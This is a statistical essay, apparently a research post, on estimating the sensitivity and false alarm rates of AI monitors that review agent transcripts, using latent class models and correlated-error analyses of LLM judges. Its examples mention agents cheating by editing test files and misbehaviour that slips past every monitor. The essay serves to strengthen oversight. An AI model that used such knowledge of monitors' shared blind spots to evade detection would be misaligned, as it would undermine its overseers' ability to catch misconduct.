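Hui and Walter showed that two detectors are enough to estimate accuracy from agreement alone if they judge transcripts from two populations with different prevalences of misbehaviour. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test is equally accurate in both populations, and the tests are conditionally independent.

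Suppose X and Y also judge 20,000 transcripts from another population.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 1,715 | 655 |
| Only X flags | 1,035 | 1,095 |
| Only Y flags | 1,085 | 1,945 |
| Neither flags | 6,165 | 16,305 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20,000 |

X flags 27.5% of population 1 and 8.75% of population 2. Its false alarm rate and J are the same in both populations, so the difference in flag rates, 0.1875, must equal J_X × (p₁ − p₂). Y flags 28% of population 1 and 13% of population 2, so J_Y × (p₁ − p₂) is 0.15. The covariance between X's and Y's verdicts is 0.0945 in population 1 and 0.021375 in population 2.

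Each covariance equals p(1 − p) × J_X × J_Y. Dividing it by 0.1875 × 0.15 cancels the Js and leaves two equations for the prevalences:

p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 3.36

p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² = 0.76.

If u and v stand for 3.36 and 0.76, some algebra gives

(p₁ − p₂)² = 1 / [1 + 2(u + v) + (u − v)²] = 1/16

p₁ + p₂ = 1 − (u − v)(p₁ − p₂).

The positive square root gives prevalences that differ by 0.25 and add up to 0.35, so they are 30% and 5%. J_X is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75, and J_Y is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. X's false alarm rate is 0.0875 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 5%, so its sensitivity is 80%. The same steps give Y a false alarm rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%.

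The negative square root gives another solution that fits the counts equally well.

| | Solution with J above zero | Mirror image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence in population 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Prevalence in population 2 | 5% | 95% |
| X's sensitivity | 80% | 5% |
| X's specificity | 95% | 20% |
| Y's sensitivity | 70% | 10% |
| Y's specificity | 90% | 30% |

The mirror image swaps the names of the two groups, so that "misbehaviour" means harmless behaviour. Every latent class model with two groups has such a pair of solutions. The standard remedy is to require J > 0. Requiring this of either X or Y is enough, because their positive covariance shows that J has the same sign for both. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) builds the rule into its models by allowing only sensitivities above the false alarm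 rate. The rule is safe for any reasonably good monitor, but not for one whose J could plausibly be below zero.

Hui and Walter tried the method on the Mantoux and Tine skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, respectively, and miss rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. In 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the miss rates were close to these estimates, at 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine. However, those patients came from the same sanatorium study, and they all had the disease, so their results provide no check on the estimated false alarm rates. Hui and Walter expected conditional independence to be reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests.

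The tuberculosis populations differed enough for a simpler method to work almost as well. It treats Mantoux as perfect and estimates Tine's false alarm rate from the school district and its miss rate from the sanatorium. This gives rates of 1.7% and 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from Hui and Walter's model. Their model is most useful when no population is nearly free of the condition and none consists mostly of cases.

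### When counting is not enough

Having as many free numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a single answer. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) note that people commonly believe it does, even though the statistician Leo Goodman disproved this in 1974.

If both populations in the X and Y example had a prevalence of 30%, the second would repeat the proportions in the first. The evaluator would still have six free numbers for six unknowns, but only three distinct equations, so X's sensitivity could again be anything from 61% to 100%. Three detectors have a similar problem if C is no better than chance. C's covariances with A and B are then zero, which leaves only the evidence from A and B.

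Extra categories can cause the same problem less visibly. Suppose an evaluator wants to distinguish harmless behaviour, honest mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour using four yes-or-no detectors. The 16 possible patterns of answers give 15 free numbers, more than the model's 14 unknowns, but the model is still not identifiable.

Similar prevalences have disrupted real studies. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, researchers studying a parasitic disease in African livestock planned to treat live animals and animals at abattoirs as two populations. The observed prevalences were similar, so the researchers combined the animals and relied partly on earlier knowledge about one of the tests.

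When the prevalences differ only slightly, the model is identifiable in theory but its estimates are unstable. The calculation divides by the differences in flag rates, so small random errors in those differences have large effects on the estimates. The formulas may even give a sensitivity above 100%. Software can restrict the estimates to possible values, but Hanada and Futami warn that this does not fix weak identification.

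### What priors can add

An evaluator can use Bayesian methods to fit a model that is not identifiable, because these methods add information from outside the data. The evaluator gives each unknown a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about it before seeing the counts, and then uses the counts to update all the priors together.

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) used this approach to study infection with the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* in 162 Cambodian refugees who had arrived in Montreal. A stool examination was positive in 25% of them and a blood test in 77%. Experts thought that the stool examination missed many infections but rarely gave a false positive, while the blood test could be positive for other reasons. The priors were based on these views but included almost no information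 about prevalence.

| | Prior median (95% interval) | Median after the data (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 50% (3–98%) | 76% (52–91%) |
| Stool examination, sensitivity | 24% (7–47%) | 31% (22–44%) |
| Stool examination, specificity | 95% (89–99%) | 96% (91–99%) |
| Blood test, sensitivity | 81% (63–92%) | 89% (80–95%) |
| Blood test, specificity | 72% (31–96%) | 67% (36–95%) |

The data gave a lot of information about prevalence but almost none about the blood test's specificity, whose interval hardly changed. Joseph and colleagues explain that only uninfected people provide evidence about specificity, and probably only about 39 of the 162 refugees were uninfected. When a condition is rare, sensitivity is hard to estimate instead, because there are few cases to learn from. An evaluator who applied this method to ordinary agent transcripts could easily end up with an estimate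 of the monitor's miss rate that barely differs from the prior.

A prior can also determine which answer an evaluator reaches when the data fit several equally well. In population 1 of the X and Y example, suppose an evaluator is sure that X's specificity is 95%. The counts then imply that X's sensitivity is 80% if the evaluator believes Y's specificity is 90%, but 95% if the evaluator believes Y's specificity is 86%. Both beliefs fit the counts perfectly, so no number of further transcripts from that population would correct a mistaken one. An evaluator might base a prior on a monitor's results on artificial attacks, but for Claude Code's monitor, a narrow prior based on such results would have badly understated the miss rate on real dangerous actions.

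This limits what larger studies can do. In *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010) considered a follow-up study meant to narrow the interval for the prevalence of *Strongyloides* from about 40 percentage points to 10. With only the two tests, even an infinite sample would not have been enough. With a third, conditionally independent test that had a sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80%, a sample of 5,660 people would have narrowed the interval to 10 points on average. A calculation that ignored the tests' errors would have given a sample size of at most 384.

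Estimating a test's sensitivity usually required more people than estimating prevalence, because only people with the disease provide evidence about sensitivity. For one combination of three tests, Dendukuri and colleagues needed 2,120 people when they assumed nothing about prevalence and 416 when they expected it to be about 70%. Some of that reduction came from knowing the prevalence better, and some from having more cases.

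### Why rare misbehaviour makes estimates imprecise

In the example with detectors A, B and C, most of the evidence about the monitor's sensitivity comes from the 280 transcripts that both B and C flagged. About 270 of these contain misbehaviour, so the share that the monitor also flagged is close to its sensitivity. The 95% interval for the estimate is about 75% to 85%. If the evaluator knew the true status of every transcript, the interval would be 76% to 84%.

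That is surprisingly precise, but the reviewer would have to read all 100,000 transcripts. With a random sample of 10,000, the interval would be about 64% to 96%. An evaluator could save work by replacing the reviewer with another monitor, but the monitors might then make the same mistakes.

Hui and Walter's method is less precise when the detectors raise many false alarms. With the 30,000 transcripts in the X and Y example, the 95% interval for X's sensitivity is about 76% to 84%. If both prevalences were a tenth as high, at 3% and 0.5%, the interval would be 43% to 100%, and restoring the original precision would take about 3.3 million transcripts. In the population with a prevalence of 0.5%, both detectors would flag about 156 of the 20,000 transcripts, but around 100 of these would be harmless and flagged by both only by coincidence. The small amount of real agreement would be hard to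 distinguish from random variation.

### Tests against held-back labels

A latent class model can fit the verdicts perfectly and still be wrong, so the best evidence for it comes from experiments where researchers have trusted labels but hide them from the model. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, using machine-learning classifiers for tasks that included predicting hospital admissions, detecting toxic comments and sorting news stories.

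Semi-supervised model evaluation is a latent class model that uses the probabilities classifiers assign instead of their yes-or-no verdicts. It estimates the joint distribution of the classifiers' scores within each class, so it does not have to assume conditional independence. It also includes a few trusted labels, which stay fixed while the algorithm alternates between estimating the other labels and the distributions. These labels help tie each group to its intended meaning and rule out the mirror-image solution, in which the classes are swapped.

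The researchers gave the method 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, then compared its estimates with the classifiers' performance on thousands of other labelled examples. The estimates included accuracy and calibration (how well a classifier's stated probabilities match what happens). Estimates from the labelled examples alone had 5.1 times the method's error. The best of the other methods tested, which included Dawid and Skene's model, had 2.4 times its error.

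These results are encouraging for tasks where every class is reasonably common. If only 0.5% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, a random sample of 100 labelled transcripts would contain no misbehaviour about 60% of the time, and the 1,000 unlabelled transcripts would contain about five cases. The trusted labels would then provide little information about what misbehaviour looks like. Labelling more of the suspicious transcripts would help, but the method would need adjusting because it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution.

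Hanada and Futami built on Hui and Walter's idea in a method that measures and improves a classifier's calibration when only unreliable labels are available. They split one set of examples into those the classifier scored high and those it scored low, instead of finding two separate populations. With two annotators, the two groups give six equations for the annotators' four error rates and the two groups' prevalences. With three or more annotators, the method can use Dawid and Skene's model without splitting the examples.

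They tested the method on four datasets, including one on income and one on credit default. They hid the original labels and simulated two to four annotators who made mistakes at different rates. On the income data, the classifiers' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 6.6 percentage points before adjustment. Adjusting the classifiers to match the averaged annotations increased this gap to 9.2 points, while adjusting them with the estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8. Two of the three versions of the correction improved calibration on all four datasets, but the other made it worse on one. The method assumes that annotators' error rates don't depend on the classifier's score, and the researchers simulated the mistakes in a way that guaranteed this.

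Hanada and Futami also tested the correction on real human mistakes, using photographs that had each been labelled by three people and dividing them into animals and vehicles. Adjusting the classifier to match the averaged human labels reduced its apparent calibration error from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points, but increased its error against the hidden reference labels. The corrected method increased the apparent error and reduced the error against the reference labels. An error estimate based only on the human labels also correctly showed which adjustment had helped. This is good evidence that the correction can work even when some of its assumptions are violated, but the test used three annotators and Dawid and Skene's model, so it did not check the two-group method. Animals and vehicles are also both common in the photographs and usually easy to tell apart.

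### Which transcripts could form two populations

Hui and Walter's method is attractive for monitors because one population can contain much more misbehaviour than ordinary use does. Suppose the monitor and reviewer from the earlier example judge 2,000 transcripts of tasks that tempt agents to cheat and 5,000 ordinary transcripts, and that 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second contain misbehaviour. If the method's assumptions held, these judgements alone, with no trusted labels, would give a 95% interval of about 73% to 87% for the monitor's sensitivity.

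To estimate the monitor's sensitivity correctly, the evaluator needs only some of the error rates to be the same in both populations. Let M be the monitor's verdict and R the reviewer's, each one for a flag and zero for a pass. Under conditional independence, the average of

(M − monitor's sensitivity) × (R − reviewer's false alarm rate)

is zero in both populations. Among misbehaving transcripts the factor for the monitor averages zero, and among harmless ones the factor for the reviewer does. These two equations determine the two rates, apart from the mirror image. The estimate therefore stays correct even if the monitor's false alarm rate or the reviewer's sensitivity differs between the populations.

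A difference in the monitor's own sensitivity between the tempting tasks and ordinary use is the greater worry. Suppose it catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the tempting tasks but only 60% in ordinary use. The method would estimate its sensitivity at 91%, which is higher than either true figure and far too high for ordinary use. The fit would still be perfect, so the error could not be detected from the data. The reviewer's false alarm rate affects the estimate less here. If that rate were 1% in the tempting tasks instead of 0.5%, the estimate would be 76% instead of 80%.

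Several pairs of populations therefore look unsuitable. Transcripts from two different models may differ in prevalence, but the monitor may also be less accurate on one model's transcripts, as Fiedler's judges were. Comparing agents told to misbehave with ordinary agents has a similar problem, because prompted misbehaviour may be easier to spot. Splitting transcripts by a classifier's suspicion score, as Hanada and Futami do, would create a large difference in prevalence. But blatant misbehaviour would tend to score higher than subtle misbehaviour, so the monitor would probably catch a larger share of the misbehaviour in the high-scoring group.

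A better pair would come from one agent doing one kind of task, with a random change that affects how often it misbehaves but not how the misbehaviour looks. For example, developers could give an agent programming problems and, in a random half of them, make some of the tests impossible to pass honestly. They could then count only one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as editing the test file, which might look much the same in both halves. The harmless transcripts might still differ, because an agent facing impossible tests would try more unusual things, and a reviewer might mistake some of these for cheating. The result would also apply only to the kind of misbehaviour counted.

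Researchers who use the method in veterinary medicine have to argue for each assumption separately. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* evaluated tests for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzanian livestock. The two populations were animals from herding communities and animals from other communities. Earlier surveys had found different infection rates in such communities. To defend the assumption that the tests were equally accurate in both populations, the researchers pointed out that the animals were mostly of similar breeds and that all the samples were tested by the same procedures. The equivalent for monitors would be to show that the agent, tools, transcript format and monitor's instructions were the same in both populations, and that the misbehaviour was of a similar kind and equally well hidden, which is the hardest part to establish without labels.

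A third population would allow a partial check. Two detectors in three populations give nine free numbers for seven unknowns, so the model could fail to fit. If the monitor's sensitivity varied irregularly between the populations, a large enough study would probably reveal it. But the check could miss a problem if two of the populations contained mainly obvious misbehaviour and the third was ordinary use, with very few cases. The ordinary transcripts would then have little influence on the fit, and the model could look adequate while overstating how much misbehaviour the monitor catches in ordinary use.

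## When detectors make the same mistakes

Some misbehaviour may look harmless to every monitor. A latent class model can then fit the verdicts perfectly and still estimate a miss rate that is far too low. Suppose three monitors judge 100,000 transcripts, 500 of which contain misbehaviour. In 400 of the 500, each monitor has a 90% chance of flagging the transcript, and the monitors' errors are independent. The other 100 contain no sign of misbehaviour that the monitors can recognise, so each monitor flags them at the same 1% rate as harmless transcripts.

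On average, each monitor catches 361 of the 500 cases, a sensitivity of 72.2%. But the 100 hidden cases produce the same patterns of verdicts as harmless transcripts, so the data look exactly as they would with 400 cases of misbehaviour and 99,600 harmless transcripts. A model that assumes conditional independence therefore estimates a prevalence of 0.4%, a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 90%, which implies a miss rate of 10% instead of the true 27.8%.

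Conditional independence fails here among the misbehaving transcripts. When one monitor misses a case, another also misses it 73% of the time, compared with 10% when the first monitor catches it. This dependence cannot be detected from the verdicts, because every row of the next table produces the same counts.

| Hidden cases | Prevalence | Each monitor's true sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.4% | 90% |
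| 100 | 0.5% | 72.2% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 45.5% |
| 3,600 | 4% | 9.9% |

More transcripts would not help to choose between the rows, and neither would a tenth monitor with the same blind spot.

### What the statistical model counts as misbehaviour

In a latent class model, "misbehaviour" means whatever makes the detectors raise flags together. Let r be the share of real misbehaviour that has this effect, and suppose the rest looks harmless to all of them. Then

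true sensitivity = r × estimated sensitivity + (1 − r) × estimated false alarm rate.

In the example, this is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 1% = 72.2%. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax about such cases. If the true status affects the verdicts only through the model's two classes, and the estimated J is not negative, the model's estimates of a detector's miss rate and false alarm rate can be too low but never too high.

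One of Spencer's examples closely resembles the invented one. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland three questions about low grades, then checked the answers against the university's records. They also fitted a latent class model to the answers alone.

| Question | Miss rate from the records | Miss rate from the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did you ever get a D or an F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
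| Did you ever get an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The formula gives almost the same r for all three questions, about 75%. So roughly a quarter of the graduates with a D or an F seem to have answered every question as if they had neither, perhaps from embarrassment or forgetfulness, and the model therefore classified them as having good grades.

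Shared false alarms cause a different problem. Suppose detectors A and B from the earlier example wrongly flag the same 300 harmless transcripts, instead of about 20 by coincidence, while the overall error rates of A, B and the reviewer, C, stay the same. The model again fits perfectly, but it now estimates a prevalence of 1.1% instead of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 41% for the reviewer instead of 90%, because it treats most of the shared false alarms as misbehaviour that the reviewer missed. The reviewer is the best of the three detectors but appears to miss the most, and A's estimated false alarm rate halves.

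### Pepe and Janes's hearing tests

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) explains such results with formulas for three tests, equivalent to the covariance formulas given earlier. The model assumes that two tests agree more often than chance would predict only because both detect the disease. If they also make the same mistakes, the model treats the resulting extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

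Pepe and Janes tried the model on three hearing tests in 666 people whose true hearing status was known. They hid that status from the model and then compared the results.

| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 42% | 54% |
| Test 1, sensitivity | 66% | 84% |
| Test 1, false alarm rate | 40% | 13% |
| Test 2, sensitivity | 63% | 76% |
| Test 2, false alarm rate | 36% | 13% |
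| Test 3, sensitivity | 75% | 90% |
| Test 3, false alarm rate | 54% | 31% |

These were poor tests, with a true J between 0.21 and 0.27, but the model estimated J at between 0.59 and 0.71. For people who were positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% chance of impaired hearing, but only 63% of them had it. For people who were negative on all three, it estimated a chance below 1%, but 23% of them had impaired hearing.

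With only three tests, the researchers could not have told from the results whether the tests shared mistakes. The model has as many unknowns as the data have independent counts, so it can reproduce the counts either way. Pepe and Janes therefore "caution strongly" against using latent class analysis with three tests. They also expect its estimates to be unreliable with more tests, because the analysis always needs some assumption that cannot be checked against the data.

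### Adding dependence to the model

The obvious repair is to let the model include shared mistakes. Vacek did this in 1985 by adding a covariance for each pair of tests, and Dendukuri and Joseph developed a Bayesian version in 2001. For detectors A and B,

chance that both flag a misbehaving transcript = S_A × S_B + cov₁

chance that both flag a harmless transcript = F_A × F_B + cov₀.

Let cov₁ be the covariance between detector A's and detector B's flags on misbehaving transcripts. Compared with independent detectors, the chance that both flag a misbehaving transcript rises by cov₁. The chance that only A flags it falls by cov₁, as does the chance that only B does, so each detector's sensitivity stays the same. If A's sensitivity is 80% and B's is 60%, cov₁ can be as high as 0.12, when A catches everything that B catches.

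Every pair of detectors adds two unknowns.

| Detectors | Free numbers | Unknowns with independence | Unknowns with all pairwise covariances |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

Having five or six detectors satisfies the count but does not guarantee a single answer. The table also omits any dependence among three or more detectors at once.

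A random-effects model has fewer unknowns to estimate. It gives each case an unobserved score for how easy it is to detect, which raises or lowers several detectors' chances of flagging it together. For example, a severe infection may be easy for every test to find. The evaluator only has to estimate how strongly the detectors respond to the score, but must assume a shape for the score's distribution, often a bell curve.

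Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that estimates of accuracy depended heavily on the assumed form of dependence, and that the data were rarely enough to identify the right form. Pepe and Janes cite the "very varied" estimates that Albert and Dodd obtained by fitting different dependence models to the same data.

In a more recent example, Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. Four of the tests detected antibodies and might make the same mistakes. The fifth was a laboratory culture, which the researchers assumed never gives a false positive.

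| Where the antibody tests may share mistakes | Culture's sensitivity | Haemagglutination test's specificity | ELISA's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nowhere | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Among infected patients | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| Among uninfected patients | 74% | 75% | 88% |
| In both groups | 67% | 76% | 95% |

The data were evidence against independence. All five tests were positive in 69 patients, but the model without dependence predicted 49. The model that allowed dependence in both groups gave the best predictions, including 65 for this count. However, the other two dependence models' predictions were almost as good, and their estimates of culture's sensitivity differ by 14 percentage points.

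### A study that checked its assumptions

Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, analysed results from five tests for the bacterium *Campylobacter* in 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. Three of the tests used antibodies to detect the bacterium, so the researchers suspected that they might make the same mistakes.

One model assumed that the five tests made mistakes independently, a second that all five shared mistakes, and a third that only the three antibody tests did. The independence model predicted that 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. The first two models failed every test of fit. The third narrowly passed, though it still mispredicted how often two pairs of tests agreed. It estimated that culture, the usual reference test, had a sensitivity of 82% (95% interval 70% to 90%), and that two of the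 antibody tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%.

Removing the antibody tests one at a time hardly changed the results, which suggests that no single antibody test distorted them. But this check could not have revealed infections that all the tests missed. The laboratories ran culture on fresh samples and the other four tests on samples they had frozen and thawed. If freezing damaged some samples, those four tests could have missed the same infections, but the chosen model linked only three of the four tests.

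It would be harder to check monitors in this way. Only about 65 of the 623 patients were infected, and only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred. If 0.5% of transcripts contained misbehaviour, an evaluator would need about 13,000 transcripts to get 65 cases.

### What better models and different detectors can do

Supporters of latent class models can reply that the alternative, treating one test as a perfect reference, is often worse. Keddie and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies, each with 500 people, half of them infected. Four of the five tests tended to make the same mistakes on infected people, and the fifth was independent. A model that wrongly assumed all five were independent gave 95% intervals for the fifth test's specificity that contained the true value only 8% of the time. Estimates for the independent test were the worst affected, as the reviewer's were when A and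 B shared false alarms. Allowing for dependence raised the figure to 97%. Treating the fifth test as a perfect reference was worse than wrongly assuming independence, because the intervals for the other four tests' specificity never contained the true value.

Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence among infected people even when researchers are unsure whether they need to, because doing so when there was no dependence reduced efficiency by at most 2%. That advice is sensible, but the successful models in the simulation had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data, and an evaluator of monitors can't be sure that theirs will. The most general model also failed computational checks in 3% to 13% of the simulated studies.

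Evaluators can also report how the sensitivity estimate changes with the share of misbehaviour assumed to be hidden from every monitor. In the opening example, the formula with r gives a sensitivity of 81% if a tenth of all misbehaviour is hidden, and 45.5% if half is. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure of 90%, but the evaluator still has to decide how large a hidden share is plausible.

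Trusted labels can replace some of that guesswork. According to a US National Institutes of Health summary of their follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd found that true labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Trusted labels also help less when misbehaviour is rare. In the opening example, no monitor flags 96,642 of the transcripts, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would contain no misbehaviour more than a third of the time.

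An evaluator would do better to use detectors that work by different means, so that fewer cases escape all of them. Besides a language model that reads transcripts, the evaluator might use a probe of the agent's internal states, or a program that compares the files before and after a session. Adding a human reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem, because people and monitors also make some of the same mistakes, as the auto mode experiment showed.

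Using one detector of a different kind is not enough, however. Suppose a file-comparison program replaces the third monitor in the opening example, and it catches 90% of all 500 cases, including the hidden ones. The three-detector model still gives a prevalence of 0.4% and a sensitivity of 90% for the two monitors. It counts the 90 hidden cases that the program catches as the program's false alarms.

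The model would no longer fit if the evaluator added another detector that can also catch the hidden cases. The program and the new detector would both flag about 92 transcripts that both monitors pass, while conditional independence would predict roughly 15. Someone who read those 92 transcripts would find the hidden misbehaviour in most of them. Reading transcripts with a surprising pattern of agreement takes little effort, and may be the most useful thing an evaluator can do with such a model.

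### How often AI judges share mistakes

Language models share many mistakes when they judge the same material. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) contains the verdicts of three older models on 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. All three models missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 4.5%. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, compared with an expected 0.3%.

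These verdicts allow a direct test of the three-detector formulas on AI judges. The next table shows what the formulas give from only the published frequencies of the eight verdict patterns.

| | Measured against expert labels | Estimated from agreement alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 65.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4, sensitivity | 79.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, sensitivity | 66.2% | 86.6% |
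| Claude 2, sensitivity | 34.5% | 42.9% |

The estimates imply that GPT-4 misses 3% of toxic responses, but it actually misses 21%. Checking the fit would not reveal this error, because the estimates reproduce all eight frequencies.

More recent panels of judges have the same weakness. A common way to describe it is the effective number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, that number is

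n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the test items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed was enough to explain the shared errors.

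Apollo Research tested models as monitors of coding agents, measuring how far each model's severity scores differed from the reference scores and whether pairs of models erred in the same direction on the same transcripts. The correlation between errors was as high as 0.78 for Claude models and was 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By the formula above, two judges with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to 1.12 independent ones. Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern.

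Errors in the reference may cause part of these correlations. If the reference score for a transcript is too high, every accurate monitor will seem to score it too low, and their apparent errors will match. If the reference were as inaccurate as the monitors, two monitors with unrelated errors would show a correlation of 0.5. But errors in the reference would affect all model families, so they do not easily explain why the Claude and GPT families stood out.

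*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that better models make more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for their accuracy.

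This evidence applies only partly to monitors. Two monitors that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always give the same answer, so evaluators need to know how often both are wrong about the same transcript, which the multiple-choice measure does not capture. Errors in the answer key may also explain some of the agreement between accurate models, since several good models would then give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Still, correlations are high in so many settings that an evaluator has no good reason to assume two language models err independently.

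### Asking one model many times

An easier way to get several verdicts is to run one monitor on the same transcript repeatedly. The verdicts can vary because language models generate text partly at random. But repetition averages out only the random part of the monitor's errors. If the monitor is wrong about what the user authorised, it will probably be wrong every time.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the original example monitor, with a sensitivity of 80%, gives the same verdict every time it reviews a transcript. After ten rounds, 1,395 transcripts have ten flags and the other 98,605 have none. Fitting a latent class model that treats the rounds as independent would give an estimated error rate of zero and a prevalence of 1.395%, although the monitor misses a fifth of all misbehaviour and 71% of its flags are false.

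Real models come surprisingly close to this. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times with each of three versions of the prompt, giving 52,500 judgements in total. On the 150 questions with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. No number of repetitions can be worth more than 1/ρ independent judgements. For the most consistent model under the standard prompt, twenty judgements would be worth 1.12 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.13.

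Zhang and Martinez compared two latent class models. The binomial model treats repeated judgements of an item as independent, given whether the answer is actually correct. The beta-binomial model gives each item its own chance of acceptance, which varies around the judge's average rate for correct or incorrect answers. An extra parameter, ρ, describes how much that chance varies. Estimating ρ as well as the error rates requires at least five judgements per item, because two different sets of values can produce the same data when there are only four.

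They fitted both models in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions) and checked the results against human labels.

| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Settings where the 95% interval contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers | 0 | 31 |
| Settings where the model underestimated the total error rate | 42 | 26 |
| Average width of that interval on the balanced questions | 4 points | 53 points |

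The beta-binomial model clearly represents uncertainty more accurately, but an interval 53 percentage points wide gives little information about a judge's accuracy. In simulations with a different fitting method, the model also performed badly when repeated judgements were very similar. With ten judgements per item, a correlation of 0.9 and a true total error rate (the sum of the two error rates) of 25%, its estimates were 19 points too low on average. The model also cannot detect a judge that is worse than chance, because it requires J to be positive. In the seven settings where the judges' J was zero or negative, it missed the true rate every time.

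Revealing the true status of 10% of the items reduced the average error in estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where J was positive. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the labelled items had nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set. The labels did not improve the ranking of individual answers, since a label for one item gives little information about another item that the judge has misjudged.

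Money is better spent on a different model than on another run of the same one. Apollo Research found that a second call to a different model beat a repeated call in almost all cases, and that its best combinations always included models from different developers. But the gains were modest. The best single monitor had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and the best group of three reached 0.92, even though Apollo chose that group after seeing the results.

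### Bounds that do not need independence

An evaluator can also calculate a range instead of a single estimate, covering every value that is possible whatever mistakes the detectors share. Without further information, that range is 0% to 100%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this for prevalence. Their argument is that misbehaving and harmless transcripts might produce identical patterns of verdicts, in which case the verdicts contain no information about prevalence. The range is no narrower if the evaluator assumes that misbehaviour produces at least as many flags as harmless behaviour, because the patterns could still be identical.

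Limits on a monitor's error rates do narrow the range. If trusted labels show that its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

prevalence ≤ share flagged / a

prevalence ≥ (share flagged − (1 − b)) / b.

The upper limit holds because the monitor flags at least a fraction a of all misbehaviour. The lower limit comes from subtracting the largest number of false alarms that b allows. Each monitor in the opening example flags 1.356% of transcripts. If its sensitivity is at least 70% and its specificity at least 98.8%, the prevalence must be between 0.16% and 1.94%. This range, from about 160 to 1,940 cases, is wide but contains the true 500. If the evaluator could guarantee only a specificity of at least 98.6%, the lower limit would be zero.

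Each monitor gives its own range for the prevalence, and the true value must lie in all of them. For the toxic responses, this method gave a range of 47% to 74% after allowing for uncertainty in the monitors' error rates. The true figure was 65%. When the calculation used only how many monitors flagged each response, and not which ones, the range widened to 31% to 79%. GPT-4's verdicts were much more informative than Claude 2's, so developers should store each monitor's verdict separately.

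The bounds take a limit on the miss rate as an input, so an evaluator cannot use them to discover that rate. If the people who made the trusted labels also overlooked the hidden cases, that limit might be wrong and the bounds could exclude the true value.

### What disagreement alone can prove

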